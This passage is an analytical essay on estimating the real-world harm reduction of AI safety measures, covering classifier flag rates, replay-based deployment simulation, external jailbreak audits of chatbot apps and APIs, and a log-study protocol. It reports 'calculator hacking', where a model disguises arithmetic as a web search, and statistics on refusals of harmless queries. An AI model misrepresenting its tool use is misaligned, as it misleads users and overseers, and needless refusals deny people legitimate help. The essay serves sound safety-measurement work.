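Most filters lack this randomness because they give the same message the same score every time, and a system prompt is usually identical for everyone using a product in a given week. Filter settings and system prompts differ because of rollout schedules, product tiers and suspicion about users, so the main argument for trusting Kireyev's estimates does not apply to them.

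The same problem applies to an output filter, even though the answers it checks are random. Two people can send the same prompt and get different answers, only one of which sets off the filter. But the filter fires on the worse answer, so the two chats also differ in how bad the answer was, which itself affects harm. Comparing them would not show what happens when the company switches the filter off.

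The rest of Kireyev's procedure is easier to reuse. Kireyev adjusts only for the user's first message, which the reply cannot have influenced. Kireyev also groups the data by user, checks the results against a second judge, and excludes cells with poor overlap. Labelling cost about $0.30 per 1,000 chats, so expense is not much of an obstacle.

The study would also be directly useful for safety if a company measured whether users obtain the harmful material within a day of a refusal, rather than whether they continue. Random sampling would again provide the comparison, at least for borderline prompts. The result would help fill the main gap in a shadow deployment, which cannot show what people do after a block.

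### What Anthropic's flag rates measure

Companies have published production figures for individual measures, but these figures need careful reading. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company reports that its new classifiers refuse 0.05 percent of harmless queries, an 87 percent drop from the 0.38 percent of the original system. The two underlying papers measured different things:

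| | Original system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| What it counts | Extra refusals with the classifiers on | Queries the classifiers flagged |
| Traffic | 5,000 sampled Claude.ai conversations | A month of shadow deployment |
| Protected model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Subject | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

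The 0.38 percent amounts to about 19 conversations. Anthropic's original paper also gives a rate of about 1.74 percent for the same method with rules that covered all four kinds of weapon. Anthropic's later paper gives 0.073 percent for a system of the older design. The new system therefore reduced refusals by 97 percent from the 1.74 percent rate, 87 percent from the 0.38 percent rate, and 32 percent from the 0.073 percent rate. The last comparison is probably the fairest, because both figures come from the same paper and both systems cover the same kinds of weapon.

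These rates include everything the classifiers flagged in a sample of real traffic, both harmless queries and any genuine attempts to get help with weapons. Harmful requests are rare, so most flags may well be false alarms, but neither paper reports a human review that would confirm this.

A flag rate also doesn't measure how much harm a classifier prevents. At 0.05 percent, a million queries produce 500 flags. Suppose reviewers found that 40 of the 500 were real attempts and that the model had already refused 30 of them. The classifier's removal effect would then be 10 harms per million queries, with 460 needless blocks. Anthropic could calculate this from its shadow deployment and would need to publish only the totals.

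### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI has gone further towards measuring production harm. In June 2026 it described Deployment Simulation, a way to estimate before release how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checks these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the same grader checks real traffic after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four reasoning models in the GPT-5 series.

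These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting it as a web search. The table gives the kind of underlying rate that OpenAI's October 2025 announcement omitted, though for reasoning models instead of the default one. At these rates, studies of rare harms need large samples. If switching off a safety measure doubled the self-harm rate from 3.7 to 7.4, a randomised trial would need about 640,000 replies in each group to detect the change reliably.

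According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, and the simulation missed the rise in emotional reliance. The method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

The forecasts were best at predicting the direction of large changes. Among types of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts were right in 7. Three of those tests' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any test prompt, so the tests could not predict any change. Still, the result is a reason not to infer too much about production from difficult prompts. On average across all 20 categories, however, the simulation did no better than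 assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations to find the source of the errors. The traffic was correct by design, so any remaining error came from an unrealistic simulation, such as tools that behaved differently. The simulation was the larger source of error in the worst forecasts. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

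They also found that, for the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more during one model's time in production than between one model and the next, though the pattern reversed for the largest changes. System prompt updates and other adjustments also happened during each deployment, so the variation is not all due to traffic. Whatever its source, this variation makes a moderate fall in harm around a launch weak evidence that the launch caused it.

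Replays avoid this problem because every version of the system starts from the same conversations. OpenAI used them to compare whole models, each with its own refusal training, but a company could also replay a stack under all four combinations. OpenAI found little benefit from simulating more than one reply when it forecast overall rates, though a filter's effect may depend more on later messages.

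### OpenAI's May 2026 report on sensitive conversations

OpenAI's report on its safety notes from earlier conversations, and the training released with them, illustrates why all four combinations matter. It gives these improvements in safe responses:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---:|---:|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations | 39% | 52% |

All four figures come from internal tests on deliberately difficult cases, so they do not measure how often harm occurs in production. Like the October 2025 figures, they are relative to unpublished baselines.

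The first row probably reflects the effect of the training, since a test with only one conversation has no earlier ones to take notes from. The second row combines the effects of the training and the notes. Subtracting one row from the other would not isolate the effect of the notes, because the tests differ.

OpenAI also rated the notes themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes. These results are useful evidence that the notes are sound, but they do not show how much the notes reduce harm. OpenAI could measure that by running the same test with the notes alone, the training alone, both and neither. This would not require withholding protection from real users, so the ethical objection to a live trial does not apply.

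### Audits from outside

Outside researchers cannot see a company's logs, but they can send the same messages to different versions of its product. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, compared chatbot apps with the same companies' programming interfaces (APIs), which usually have fewer safeguards. They made 420 attempts, each over several messages, to obtain harmful content in English or French:

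| Company | Attacks that succeeded through the API | Attacks that succeeded in the app |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 62% | 38% |
| Google | 62% | 67% |
| Meta | Not available | 5% |

With around 60 attempts on each system, the 24-point gap in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not be due to ChatGPT's extra safeguards either. The API test used GPT-5.3-chat, while the app mostly served a smaller model and sometimes a stronger one. Steel and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate the effect of the safeguards from the effect of the change of model. An API may also have filters of its own, so testing it does not necessarily show how the bare model behaves. To isolate the effect of the app's safeguards, researchers would need access to the same model version with and without them, which only the company can provide.

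The gap for Google's Gemini is small enough to be due to chance. In Meta's app, a classifier blocked attacks before the model could answer. The audit had no API to compare the app with, so it could not show how many of those attacks the model would have refused by itself.

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) audit models repeatedly in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They collected 3,121 texts from Wikipedia on 421 topics, and every two weeks their system prompts models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat the texts and records the refusals. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 percent. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse far more content about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began to refuse content about medication abortion, though OpenAI had announced neither change.

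Because the texts stay the same, a change in the traffic mix cannot explain these jumps. The audit cannot identify which part of the system changed, and it measures refusals of encyclopedic text, not harm. But the method would take little work to add to a log study. A company that sent a fixed set of messages through its full stack every day could spot changes missing from its release records and avoid pooling data from before and after them.

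### A protocol for a log study

Suppose a company uses both a filter and refusal training, has a log of 10 million conversations, and wants to know whether it can remove the filter. The steps below put the methods from the earlier sections in order.

1. Define the harm and the combinations. The company writes down exactly what counts as harm, such as working malware code that reaches the user. It treats further attempts within a day as part of the same conversation, so that a successful retry counts. It classifies conversations by which measures were enabled, not by which fired. It also names the effect it needs, here the filter's removal effect, and the smallest value that would change its decision, say 5 harms per 100,000. All of this should happen before anyone sees the results. OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance for the same reason, although it later revised them and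 corrected errors.

2. Tabulate overlap. Before fitting any model, the company counts the conversations under each combination, by type of traffic:

| Traffic | Neither | Filter only | Training only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| App, ordinary accounts | 400,000 | 900,000 | 700,000 | 6,000,000 |
| App, flagged accounts | 0 | 40,000 | 0 | 160,000 |
| Business customers | 300,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 |

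Flagged accounts always had the filter, so the log cannot show what would happen without it. The study has to exclude these accounts, which produce only 2 percent of conversations but perhaps much of the harm. The company then repeats the count for each week. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) shows why weeks matter. During a live trial on a design platform, the platform's operator replaced the default model, and the server error rate in the control group fell from 1.303 to 0.328 percent. That drop was about 19 times as large as the increase in errors that the tested feature caused after the upgrade.

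3. Fix the features. The models may use only what the company recorded before the measures could act: the first message, the account's history, the country, the product, the date and every input to the rule that assigned the filter. The model's answer, later messages and the filter's verdict are off limits, because the measures can change them. The same may be true of the first message for long-standing users.

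4. Estimate. The company has people label a sample of conversations under every combination to correct the AI judge. It then runs cross-fitted AIPW, grouped by user, with several kinds of prediction model. Suppose that switching off the filter would add 10 harms per 100,000. The standard error would be about 2 if every conversation were independent. If it is 3 after grouping by user, the 95 percent interval runs from about 4 to 16.

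5. Test the estimate. The company repeats the analysis with an outcome that the filter could not have affected, such as violations from before it was enabled, and should find no effect. It also relabels the data with a second judge and checks whether the result depends on a few conversations with large weights. The best test is an artificial log, built from replays with and without the filter, in which AIPW should recover the known difference.

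6. Report bounds. The company removes the account's past violations from the models to see how much they matter. Suppose they explain 0.05 percent of the remaining variation in harm and improve the precision of predicting who gets the filter by 1 percent. By the formula for hidden confounding, an equally strong unrecorded factor could shift the estimate by about 10 harms per 100,000. The possible effects then run from 0 to 20, or from about −6 to 26 with random error included.

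The range in this example includes both a filter that does nothing and one that prevents more than half of the harm that would otherwise occur. The company should publish the whole range, state that it excludes flagged accounts, and run a small randomised holdout among ordinary accounts before retiring the filter.
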